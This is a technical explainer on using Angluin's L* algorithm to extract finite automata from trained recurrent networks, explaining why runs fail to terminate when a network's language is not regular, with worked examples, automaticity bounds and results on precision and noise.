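# When L* Does Not Terminate: Extracting Automata from Recurrent Networks That Do Not Implement a Regular Language

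## How L* learns an automaton from a recurrent network

L* is an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about which strings the automaton should accept. Dana Angluin published it in 1987 as a result in learning theory that assumes an idealised teacher who knows every answer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent neural network as the teacher, as far as they knew for the first time. Such a network has learned from examples to sort strings into two groups, but it does so through long vectors of real numbers that are hard for people to interpret. People can draw and inspect an automaton that sorts strings the same way, and check it by machine. Extraction methods that query the network, rather than work from a fixed set of recorded runs, are still based mainly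 on extensions of L*, according to *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025).

L* is proven to terminate under certain conditions. If a network does not meet them, the automata that L* proposes can keep growing until someone stops the run.

### Strings, automata and networks

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. The empty string, written ε, has no symbols. In automata theory, a language is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

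A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. Each state and symbol together determine exactly one next state. The DFA reads a string from left to right, moving to the next state after each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, two states are enough for the language of strings with an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state, each 0 leaves it unchanged, and the start state is the accepting one. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it, and a DFA is minimal if no DFA with fewer states accepts the same language.

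A DFA's only memory is its current state. The two-state machine above tracks parity but not the actual count. Some languages need more memory than any fixed number of states can hold. The standard example is the set of strings of balanced parentheses, nested to any depth.

A recurrent network also reads a string one symbol at a time, but its memory, the hidden state, is a vector of real numbers. The hidden state starts as a fixed vector h₀. At each step a function g computes the next vector from the current one and the incoming symbol, and after the last symbol a classifier maps the final vector to "accept" or "reject". Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, point out that this makes the network a deterministic automaton too, though possibly an infinite one. It accepts or rejects every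 finite string, including strings far longer than any in its training data, so it defines a language, which may differ from the one its trainers intended.

### The observation table

L* stores the answers it receives in an observation table, with rows labelled by prefixes and columns by suffixes. The cell in row s and column e holds 1 if the string se (s followed by e) belongs to the language, and 0 otherwise. Khodier, Schaeffer and Shallit (2025) give the exact conditions in *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic*: the set S of main prefixes contains every prefix of its members, the set E of suffixes contains every suffix of its members, and the table has a row for every string that extends a member of S by one symbol.

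A row works as a fingerprint. It records what happens to a prefix under each continuation tried so far. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix leads one of them to acceptance and the other to rejection, so no correct DFA can send both to the same state. If their rows match, L* provisionally treats them as the same state, and a suffix added later may still separate them. (Prefixes that no suffix whatever can separate form a Nerode class, and a minimal DFA has one state for each such class.)

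L* can build a DFA from the table only when the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed when the row of every one-symbol extension equals the row of some member of S, so every transition leads to a state. If an extension's row matches no row in S, L* moves that extension into S. The table is consistent when appending the same symbol to any two members of S with equal rows gives prefixes whose rows are also equal. Otherwise, the next state would depend on which of the two prefixes represented the current state. *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) describes how L* repairs an inconsistency. If appending symbol a to both prefixes gives rows that differ at suffix e, L* adds ae as a new column, where the two original rows differ.

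Once both conditions hold, each distinct row in S becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, a 1 in the ε column marks an accepting state, and the symbol a leads from the row of s to the row of sa. L* submits this DFA as its hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the teacher rejects it, they must return a counterexample, a string that the DFA gets wrong. The original algorithm then adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) describes a later variant that adds all the suffixes to E instead, so the table is always consistent.

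### A complete run

L*'s first hypothesis is already correct for the language of strings with an even number of 1s, so that example doesn't show how L* revises a wrong hypothesis. This section instead uses the language of strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three, including zero.

At the start, S and E contain only ε. L* makes membership queries for ε, 0 and 1, and the teacher answers yes, yes and no. The row for 1 has a 0 (no) entry, and no row in S does, so the table is not closed. L* moves 1 into S and queries the extensions 10 and 11, and the teacher answers no to both. In the table below, the one-symbol extensions are in italics.

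| Prefix | ε |
|---|---|
| ε | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| *0* | 1 |
| *10* | 0 |
| *11* | 0 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two members of S have different rows. The hypothesis has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no 1. L* submits it, and the teacher rejects it with the counterexample 111, which has three 1s and belongs to the language.

L* adds 11 and 111 to S and queries 110, 111, 1110 and 1111, with the answers no, yes, yes and no. The table is still closed but no longer consistent. The prefixes 1 and 11 both have the row 0, but appending 1 to them gives 11, which the teacher rejects, and 111, which the teacher accepts. L* therefore adds the suffix 1 as a column. Filling it takes five new membership queries, for 01, 101, 1101, 11101 and 11111, of which the teacher accepts only 1101.

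| Prefix | ε | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |
| *0* | 1 | 0 |
| *10* | 0 | 0 |
| *110* | 0 | 1 |
| *1110* | 1 | 0 |
| *1111* | 0 | 0 |

S now has three distinct rows, (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), one for each remainder on division by three. Reading a 1 moves the machine to the state for the next remainder, and reading a 0 keeps it in the same state. L* submits this three-state DFA, the teacher accepts it, and the run ends after 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

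The first table was closed and consistent, but the automaton built from it was wrong. The table contained no evidence of a third state, so L* could go further only because the teacher returned the counterexample 111.

### Angluin's guarantee

Angluin proved that if the target language is regular and the teacher answers every query correctly, L* terminates and returns the minimal DFA for that language. The running time is polynomial in the number of states of that DFA, the size of the alphabet, and the length of the longest counterexample the teacher gives.

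*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives a short proof for a slightly later version of the algorithm. Let the minimal DFA have n states, the alphabet k symbols, and the longest counterexample m symbols. Two prefixes that lead the minimal DFA to the same state get the same answer under every suffix, so the table has at most n distinct rows. Each rejected hypothesis forces at least one new distinct row, so L* makes at most n equivalence queries. A binary search through each counterexample finds the new row and the suffix that separates it, using about log m membership queries. Filling the table takes at most n²(1 + k) more membership queries, which is 27 for a three-state target over two symbols.

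The guarantee requires the language to be regular and the equivalence answers to be correct. Regularity is needed because the argument relies on the hypothesis gaining states until it has n, and no such n exists for a non-regular language. Equivalence answers are correct if the teacher accepts a hypothesis only when it is right on every string, and otherwise returns a string on which it is wrong. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) includes both conditions in its statement of the result, guaranteeing the minimal DFA only if the answers to both kinds of query follow a given regular language.

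### What changes when the teacher is a network

Membership queries still work when the target is a recurrent network. Each one is answered by running the network on the string and checking whether it accepts. The answer is exact because L* is learning the network's own behaviour. If a network trained on the even-number-of-1s language misclassifies some string of eighty symbols, that error is part of the language L* has to learn.

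Equivalence queries are harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to compare and no finite list of hidden states to check. Weiss and colleagues judged in 2018 that an exact answer was "likely to be intractable". In practice, the teacher searches for a counterexample and accepts the hypothesis if it finds none.

The teacher can search for a counterexample by random sampling. It draws strings from a chosen distribution, runs the network and the hypothesis on each, and returns the first string they classify differently. Angluin proposed this variant, which also works on other architectures because it uses only the network's classifications.

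How many samples are enough depends on how much error one will tolerate. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, who sample trees rather than strings, draw

nᵢ = (1/α) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

samples at the i-th equivalence query. A hypothesis that errs on more than a share α of the distribution survives nᵢ independent draws with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. Added up over all queries, the chance of ever accepting such a hypothesis stays below δ. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the first query takes 369 samples and the tenth 993. The promise covers only the distribution that supplied the samples, however. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate strings by stopping with a fixed probability p before each further symbol, which gives a mean length of 1/p − 1. At p = 0.1 the mean is nine symbols, and only about one string in 200 reaches fifty. A hypothesis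 could be wrong on every string that long and still pass.

The alternative is to use the network's hidden vectors. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of these vectors into finitely many regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second DFA, a finite abstraction of the network. They explore this abstraction and the hypothesis in parallel, and where the two conflict, they run the relevant strings through the network to see which is wrong. If the hypothesis is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. They fix errors in the abstraction by splitting a region, then compare again.

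Random sampling and the abstraction both work well on easy targets. Weiss and colleagues tried them on networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that serve as a standard test. Sampling up to 1,000 strings per query recovered all seven in about ten seconds each, and the abstraction took less than one second. But on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, random sampling found only two counterexamples for one network and three for another in 400 seconds, while the abstraction found ten and nine. A string drawn uniformly from that alphabet almost never contains properly nested parentheses, so the sampler rarely produced the strings on which the hypotheses failed.

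Both methods check a counterexample against the network before returning it, so neither will reject a correct hypothesis, but either can accept a wrong one. Weiss and colleagues showed how easily this happens when they removed two safeguards from their method, a fine initial division of the hidden space and a batch of random strings to test before accepting a hypothesis. The networks had learned from DFAs of five or ten states, but in 17 of 18 experimental settings the extracted automata averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 states. Across all the settings, the automata agreed with their networks on only 54 to 75 per cent of test strings. Even with the safeguards in place, agreement between hypothesis and abstraction does not prove that either matches the network.

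A run therefore tends to end too early when the second premise fails, and too late, if at all, when the first fails. Good training does not rule out a failure of the first premise. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a network can generalise well on a regular language with no guarantee that its own language is regular. A better search for counterexamples prolongs such a run, because there is always another to find. Weiss and colleagues, who impose time or size limits for this reason among others, acknowledge that their method "may continue to refine its hypothesis indefinitely", giving the example of a network that has learned a non-regular language.

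## Why the hypotheses keep growing when the language is not regular

On a non-regular language, L* never terminates if the teacher answers correctly, because the language has infinitely many kinds of prefix and a DFA needs a separate state for each kind. The endless refinement that Weiss and colleagues allow for is therefore not due to a weakness in their search for counterexamples.

### Nerode classes

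A suffix e separates two prefixes x and y if exactly one of xe and ye belongs to the language. Two prefixes are in the same Nerode class if no suffix separates them. For example, the language of strings with an even number of 1s has two classes, one for each parity.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many Nerode classes, and that the minimal DFA then has exactly one state per class. If a DFA with n states recognizes the language, there are at most n classes, since two prefixes that reach the same state get the same answer under every suffix. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA in which reading the symbol a leads from the class of x to the class of xa. This transition doesn't depend on which member of the class is chosen, because if a suffix e separated xa from ya, the suffix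 ae would separate x from y.

The language of balanced parentheses is not regular. Three closing parentheses balance a prefix of three opening ones but not a prefix of four, and the same argument separates any two different numbers of opening parentheses. Each number therefore has its own class, so a DFA would need infinitely many states.

### Every counterexample adds a state

Two prefixes with different rows in the observation table lie in different Nerode classes, because the suffix for any column where the rows differ distinguishes them. The hypothesis therefore never has more states than the language has classes. It can have fewer, because prefixes from different classes may share a row.

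When the teacher rejects a hypothesis H with a counterexample w, L* adds w and its prefixes to S and repairs the table until it is closed and consistent again. The repaired table gives a new hypothesis H′. L* never deletes a column, so rows that differed before still differ, and H′ has at least as many states as H.

H′ cannot have the same number of states as H. If it did, every row in the new table would match the row of some prefix that already stood for a state of H. Rows that match in all the columns also match in the old ones, so every transition of H′ would be a transition of H. The start state and accepting states would also be the same, so H′ would be the same machine as H. But H misclassifies w, and H′ classifies it correctly. This is because w is now in S, and reading any member of S takes H′ to that member's row, where the ε column holds the teacher's answer. So H′ has at least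 one more state than H.

The first hypothesis has at least one state, so after k rejections the current hypothesis has at least k + 1 states. If the language has N Nerode classes, L* makes at most N − 1 wrong hypotheses, and often fewer. *Learning automata and transducers* (Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile, 2020) traces a run on the language {a} over the alphabet {a}. This language has three classes, which are ε, a, and all longer strings. L* makes one wrong hypothesis, a two-state machine that accepts every string of odd length, and then finds the correct DFA.

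A non-regular language has infinitely many Nerode classes, so L* never reaches a hypothesis with enough states. Every hypothesis accepts a regular language, so it differs from the target on some string. A correct teacher returns such a string, and the next hypothesis is larger. Colcombet and colleagues describe a run as a series of ever finer partitions of the strings that converges to the partition into Nerode classes. Their generalised version of L* needs a separate finiteness assumption to guarantee that it terminates.

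The growth argument requires only that the counterexamples be genuine, and those from random sampling and the abstraction are. The run still ends if a search finds no counterexample, but when the language is not regular, the accepted hypothesis is always wrong.

### Each round ends, but no round is the last

L* has two nested loops. The inner loop repairs the table, and the outer loop submits hypotheses and processes counterexamples. When the language is not regular, only the outer loop runs forever.

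The inner loop terminates for any language. A table with k columns of 0s and 1s has at most 2ᵏ different rows. Each time L* finds that the table is not closed, it moves a prefix into S whose row differs from those of all existing members, so with a fixed set of columns it can do this at most 2ᵏ times.

Repairing an inconsistency adds a column, which raises that limit, but these repairs also run out. The surplus of S is the number of its members minus the number of distinct rows they have. Each repair reduces the surplus because it separates members of S that had shared a row. Closing the table never increases the surplus, since each prefix it adds has a new row. Only a counterexample increases it, by at most one for each of its symbols. A round therefore adds finitely many columns, with finitely many additions to S between them.

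A single round can still take a long time. In one run on a bracket language, Weiss and colleagues gave L* a first counterexample of 57 symbols, and L* was still working on its second hypothesis when the run reached its 400-second limit.

### A worked example: aⁿbⁿ

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's: ε, ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. It is not regular because a prefix of i a's can be completed by i b's but not by any other number of b's, so each i gives a different equivalence class, and there are infinitely many.

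Suppose the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. L* starts with ε as its only prefix and only suffix. The teacher accepts ε and rejects a and b, so the table is not closed. L* moves a into S and queries aa and ab, and the teacher accepts only ab. Italics again mark the one-symbol extensions.

| Prefix | ε |
|---|---|
| ε | 1 |
| a | 0 |
| *b* | 0 |
| *aa* | 0 |
| *ab* | 1 |

The first hypothesis has two states. It treats b like a because both have the row 0, so it accepts bb. The teacher returns bb as the counterexample, and L* adds b and bb to S. The prefixes a and b share a row, but ab is in the language and bb is not, so L* adds the suffix b as a column. The second hypothesis has three states. It returns to the start state after reading ab, so it accepts ε, ab, abab and so on.

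The shortest strings that this hypothesis gets wrong are abab and aabb. If the teacher returns abab, L* adds ab, aba and abab to S and finds another inconsistency. The prefixes ε and ab share a row, but when a is appended to each, the suffix b separates the results, a and aba. L* therefore adds the column ab. The table below groups the prefixes that have the same row.

| Prefixes | ε | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
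| ε | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, bb, aba, abab, *aa* and seven other extensions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third hypothesis has four states and accepts only ε and ab. It treats aa like b, which no suffix can turn into a string of the language. Appending bb to aa gives aabb, which is in the language, but the table has no column for bb yet. The teacher returns aabb, L* adds the columns bb and abb, and the fourth hypothesis has six states.

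In every round from here on, the hypothesis accepts aⁱbⁱ for every i up to some n, and the teacher returns aⁿ⁺¹bⁿ⁺¹. L* then adds two columns, bⁿ⁺¹ and abⁿ⁺¹, and the hypothesis gains two states.

| Hypothesis | States | Strings it accepts | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ε, ab, bb, aab and others | bb |
| 2 | 3 | ε, ab, abab, ababab, … | abab |
| 3 | 4 | ε, ab | aabb |
| 4 | 6 | ε, ab, aabb | aaabbb |
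| 5 | 8 | ε, ab, aabb, aaabbb | aaaabbbb |
| n + 2 | 2n + 2 | aⁱbⁱ for i from 0 to n | aⁿ⁺¹bⁿ⁺¹ |

The language capped at n has 2n + 2 Nerode classes. A DFA for it needs n + 1 states to count the a's from 0 to n. After the first b, no further a is allowed, and the DFA needs another n states to record how many b's remain, from n − 1 down to 0. The last state is a rejecting sink for strings that no suffix can extend to a string in the language.

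None of these states can merge. A prefix of fewer than n a's can be extended with another a and still be completed to a word in the language, but a prefix ending in b cannot. Prefixes that lack different numbers of b's need different suffixes. At n = 20 there are 21 + 20 + 1 = 42 states.

Balanced brackets of a single type need fewer states. If nesting is limited to depth d, the DFA has d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and a sink. An opening bracket may follow a closing one, so the DFA can use the same states whether the depth is rising or falling.

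In the worked run, the table grows much faster than the automaton. When the cap reaches 20, S holds 235 prefixes, and the table has 471 rows and 41 columns. L* has filled 19,311 cells to find 42 distinct rows, far fewer than the 2⁴¹ that 41 columns permit. Raising the cap to 40 roughly doubles the number of DFA states, to 82, but increases the number of cells about sevenfold, to 140,211.

### The same language in a trained network

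Weiss and colleagues observed this progression in a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with two layers and a hidden dimension of 50. An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. They trained the network as a language model, so after each prefix it outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end-of-string marker. The training data were 5,000 strings, all of the form aⁿbⁿ, with repeats and an average length of 50.

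L* needs a teacher that accepts or rejects strings, so a threshold of 0.1 converts the network's probabilities into decisions. The network counts as accepting a string if it gives each symbol a probability of at least 0.1 where it occurs, and gives the end marker at least 0.1 after the last symbol.

In 400 seconds L* produced a series of DFAs that eventually approximated aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 20. The last three hypotheses took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build, and L* had spent 53 seconds on the next one when time ran out. Those four refinements took 216 seconds, more than half of the run. The teacher found each counterexample in under five seconds.

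Most of the time was therefore spent building the table, as in the worked run, rather than searching for counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues suggest TTT, a more efficient relative of L*, as a possible improvement. A faster learner would reach a higher cap in the same time, but it would still not finish if the network's language is not regular.

The string with n = 20 has forty symbols, fewer than the average training string, so the run does not test whether this network still matches a's with b's in strings longer than any it was trained on.

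### How fast the automata have to grow

For the language aⁿbⁿ, L* needs two more states for every two symbols of added length. Other languages require much faster growth. The standard measure of this growth is automaticity, which Glaister and Shallit define in *Automaticity III*. The automaticity of a language L at length n, written A_L(n), is the number of states in the smallest DFA that agrees with L on every string of at most n symbols. Any hypothesis that is correct up to length n therefore has at least A_L(n) states.

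The smallest such DFA may accept wrong strings longer than n, which can save states. In the worked run, the second hypothesis has three states and is correct up to length three. The DFA for the language capped at n = 1 is correct up to the same length but has four states.

Automaticity also equals the size of the largest set of prefixes in which every two have a separating suffix that keeps both extended strings within n symbols. It therefore counts the Nerode classes that can be distinguished using strings of at most n symbols. As n increases, this count stops growing if the language is regular and grows without bound if it is not.

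Richard Karp proved that this growth cannot be arbitrarily slow. Shallit (2000), in *Automaticity and Rationality*, states the theorem as follows: if L is not regular, then

A_L(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2

for infinitely many n. The bound is the best possible, since the theorem becomes false with a smaller number than 2 or a larger one than 3. It rules out logarithmic growth, for example. It does not hold at every length, however, and the automaticity of a non-regular language can stay below it for a while. A finite run in which the hypotheses grow more slowly than the bound is therefore no proof that the language is regular.

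The automaticity of some languages grows almost this slowly. Shallit gives the example of strings with equally many 0s and 1s, whose automaticity is exactly n + 1. A DFA for this language tracks the difference between the two counts. To classify all strings up to length 40 correctly, it needs 41 states, one for each difference from −20 to 20, because a string with a larger difference cannot reach equal counts within 40 symbols.

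Strings that consist of some word written twice, such as 011011, are at the other extreme. Halfway through, a DFA must be in a different state for each possible word of that length, because each word needs a different second half. Glaister and Shallit show that the DFA must have at least 2ⁿᐟ² states for even n, which is 32 at length 10 and 1,048,576 at length 40. They also construct, for every whole number k, a language whose automaticity grows in proportion to nᵏ.

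A proof of exponential growth can still be uninformative for short strings. For the prime numbers written in binary with the last digit first, Shallit reports a lower bound on the number of states proportional to 2ⁿᐟ⁴³, which doubles only every 43 symbols. No language over two symbols needs more than about 2ⁿ⁺²/n states when n is large.

The string length up to which a DFA of a given size can be correct therefore varies widely between languages. A DFA with 42 states can be correct for aⁿbⁿ on every string of up to 41 symbols, but for the language of words written twice, a DFA needs at least 64 states to be correct on every string of up to 12 symbols.

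### Correctness up to a given length

If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample and L* keeps it in the table, a run that never ends still converges on the language. That is, for any length ℓ, there is a round after which every hypothesis is correct on all strings of up to ℓ symbols.

The proof works by counting the possible counterexamples. There are 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 strings of length at most ℓ over a two-symbol alphabet. Whenever a hypothesis is wrong on one of them, the teacher returns a string from this set. It never returns the same string twice, because every later hypothesis agrees with all the answers in the table. So at most 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 hypotheses can be wrong on strings this short, and every hypothesis after the last of these is correct on all strings up to length ℓ.

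The actual number of wrong hypotheses is usually far smaller than the bound. In the run on aⁿbⁿ, every hypothesis from the twelfth on is correct on all strings of up to 21 symbols, while the general bound for that length allows over four million wrong hypotheses. The bound is larger for variants of L* that store only one separating suffix from each counterexample. Such a variant may misclassify the same string again, but each time the string is a counterexample, the variant adds a new suffix of it as a column, so a string of m symbols can be a counterexample at most m times.

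If the teacher returns longer counterexamples than necessary, a short error may never be corrected. Suppose the alphabet has a third symbol c, and the language is aⁿbⁿ plus the single string ccc. The teacher can return the same counterexamples as before (bb, abab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), all of which are genuine and make the hypothesis larger. But every column then consists only of a's and b's. Without the column c or cc, the row for the prefix c contains only 0s, so no suffix appears to lead from c to an accepted string. Every hypothesis therefore rejects ccc, however many states it has.

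Neither random sampling nor the abstraction guarantees a shortest counterexample. Weiss and colleagues' random sampler tries lengths in ascending order, but it tries at most 1,000 strings of each length. On one of their networks trained on balanced parentheses and letters, it returned (()i)ma and missed the shorter (()), which is one of 614,656 possible strings of length four.

A teacher could guarantee a shortest counterexample by testing every string in order of length. For aⁿbⁿ capped at n = 20, it would have to run the network on more than four trillion strings before reaching the first error, at length 42.

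A weaker condition is enough for one fixed length ℓ. Whenever a hypothesis is wrong on some string of at most ℓ symbols, the teacher must return such a string, but it need not be the shortest. With a two-symbol alphabet, testing every string of up to 15 symbols takes 65,535 runs of the network. If the hypothesis passes, it is correct up to that length, and the teacher can look for longer counterexamples by any method.

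## Which recurrent networks implement a non-regular language

A recurrent network can implement a non-regular language only if its hidden state can take infinitely many values. On a real computer it can take only finitely many, so the network always implements a regular language. But the smallest DFA for that language may have far more states than any run of L* could build, and L* then behaves as it would on a non-regular language.

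### Networks with unlimited precision

In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that even a simple recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A simple recurrent network, also called an Elman network, computes its new hidden state as

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

where the vector xₜ encodes the current symbol, and training sets W, U and b. The function tanh, or a similar one, squashes every value into a fixed range, here between −1 and 1.

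The proof gets unlimited memory by using numbers with unlimited digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes how a later version of the construction stores a stack of binary symbols in one number g. To push a 0 onto the stack, the network replaces g with g/4 + 1/4. Starting from an empty stack at 0, successive pushes give 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, approaching 1/3, so the network has to distinguish ever smaller differences. Weiss and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 zeros fit into a 32-bit number, but in the standard 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant bits, g stops changing after 12 pushes.

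The construction also lets the network keep computing for any number of steps after the last symbol, whereas the networks that L* queries take one step per symbol and then answer. Weiss and colleagues add that training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights. The idealised model is still common in theoretical work, however. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the reason no general algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network's answers are robust to small changes in the input.

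### The finite-precision objection

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network's hidden state has finitely many possible values. The network is therefore a finite automaton with these values as its states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages. To show that every regular language is recognised by such a network, the proof turns any DFA into a network with one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, so six units are enough for the three-state DFA in the first worked run.

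The objection is correct, but it allows an enormous number of states. Take a network with two layers of 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common design described below. Its hidden state has 100 numbers of 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits in total, and so at most 2³²⁰⁰ possible values, which is about 10⁹⁶³. Since L* makes fewer wrong hypotheses than the language has Nerode classes, a run with a perfect teacher would terminate within 2³²⁰⁰ rounds. A computer running a billion rounds per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2⁸⁹ rounds.

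The language may have far fewer classes than this limit allows. The same GRU network could implement the language of strings with an even number of 1s, which needs only two states. Extraction therefore depends in practice on whether the language has a DFA with few enough states for L* to build.

The objection also assumes that the memory has a fixed size, so it does not cover a network with a stack that grows with the input. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the objection applies to the neural Turing machine, whose external memory tape does not grow with the input.

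### How an LSTM counts

At limited precision, the architecture makes a large difference to which languages a network can represent. An LSTM has a second vector besides its hidden state, called the cell state, and updates each of its entries by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed value c̃ lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. At their extreme values, they turn the cell into a counter:

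| Operation | f | i | c̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

To recognise aⁿbⁿ, the network adds 1 to a cell for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. On aaabbb, the cell's value goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Other units record whether a b has appeared, and the network accepts if the count is back at zero and no a has followed a b.

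A GRU has no separate cell, and a single gate z controls both what it keeps and what it adds:

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ

In a GRU, the weights of the old and new values always add up to 1, so a GRU that keeps the old value in full adds nothing to it. Because both values lie between −1 and 1, their weighted average does too. A simple recurrent network has a similar problem because tanh squashes its state into the same range at every step. Either network can count in small steps within this range, but Weiss and colleagues argue that such a count is unstable and fails soon after it goes beyond the values reached in training.

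An LSTM with its gates at their extremes closely resembles a counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a few counters. Such a machine can recognize aⁿbⁿ with one counter and aⁿbⁿcⁿ with two. Weiss and colleagues prove that no number of counters is enough to recognize palindromes with a marked centre, such as abxba. After n symbols, a machine with q states and k counters can be in at most q(2n + 1)ᵏ configurations, since each counter lies between −n and n. A machine with three states and one counter therefore has at most 39 possible configurations after six symbols, but there are 64 strings of six a's and b's, so at least two strings must lead to the same configuration, and the machine cannot distinguish which one it has to match in reverse.

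By the same formula, a DFA needs at most q(2n + 1)ᵏ states to match the counter machine on all strings of up to n symbols. This bound is polynomial in n, so counting alone never requires the exponential growth in hypotheses seen with words written twice.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, divides the architectures in the same way but uses a different method. He multiplies all of a network's weights by an ever larger factor, which drives every gate to 0 or 1 and every tanh to −1 or 1. In this limit, a simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2ᵏ states and a GRU at most 3ᵏ, so both recognise exactly the regular languages. The number of values an LSTM's cell can take grows with the string's length, and LSTMs recognise some non-regular languages as well. The bound for GRUs still allows very large automata, with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states for the GRU network with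 100 units.

### How counting fails in trained networks

Training brings the gates close to 0 and 1 but rarely to exactly those values. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After n of each, it holds 0.01n instead of 0, so at n = 100 the count is off by 1.

Their trained LSTM, which had one layer of ten units and learned from examples with n up to 100, failed in this way. It classified aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256, then began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. A GRU of the same size accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ for n above 38, well within its training range. On 1,000 test strings with roughly equal numbers of a's and b's, the LSTM classified all of them correctly and the GRU 87 per cent.

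A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different failure. If f is 0.999 and each a adds 1, the cell value cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, so long runs of a's of different lengths lead to almost the same value.

Even an LSTM with perfect gates would eventually stop counting. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so the cell stays at that value however many more a's follow. The network's language is therefore regular, consistent with the finite-precision objection, but its minimal DFA has 33,554,434 states. If the run on aⁿbⁿ in the previous section continued to that point, its observation table would have about 10²² cells, although a program with one counter could describe the network's language in a few lines.

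Choosing a GRU or a simple recurrent network does not guarantee a small DFA either. Merrill trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n between 5 and 1,000. When he tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200, all three predicted at least 99.9 per cent of symbols correctly. He suggests that GRUs failed in the earlier experiments because they learned to classify whole strings, which may be a harder way to learn counting than predicting each symbol. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, also describes recurrent networks that learned to predict non-regular languages and generalised in ways that no DFA can.

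Merrill then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the networks' states at each step. Accuracy fell to 49.9 per cent for the simple recurrent network and 53.9 per cent for the GRU, but stayed at 99.9 per cent for the LSTM. At that accuracy, the LSTM could still make about four errors per string of more than 4,000 symbols, so it may have been counting only approximately.

### What noise rules out

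Merrill's experiment fits an older theoretical result. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, concluded that recurrent networks with noise in their states can perform only finite-state computations. His proof had a technical error, which Casey (1998) corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved a similar result for a wider range of systems and for arbitrarily small noise.

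A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose noise can shift each hidden value by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the network must still classify every string correctly. Two prefixes from different Nerode classes can then never lead to the same hidden state. In a network with one hidden unit, each class needs its own interval of width 0.2, and the range from −1 to 1 has room for at most ten. With k units there is room for at most 10ᵏ classes. This limit is finite, so the language is regular, but for 100 units the limit is 10¹⁰⁰.

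An LSTM's cell has no fixed range, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But noise accumulates in the cell. If each step adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the error in the count has standard deviation 1 after 100 steps.

The kind of noise also matters. Gaussian noise is usually small but occasionally shifts the state a lot. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise cannot reliably recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0. Each step erases some of the information about earlier symbols, so for long strings the answer can depend only on the last few symbols.

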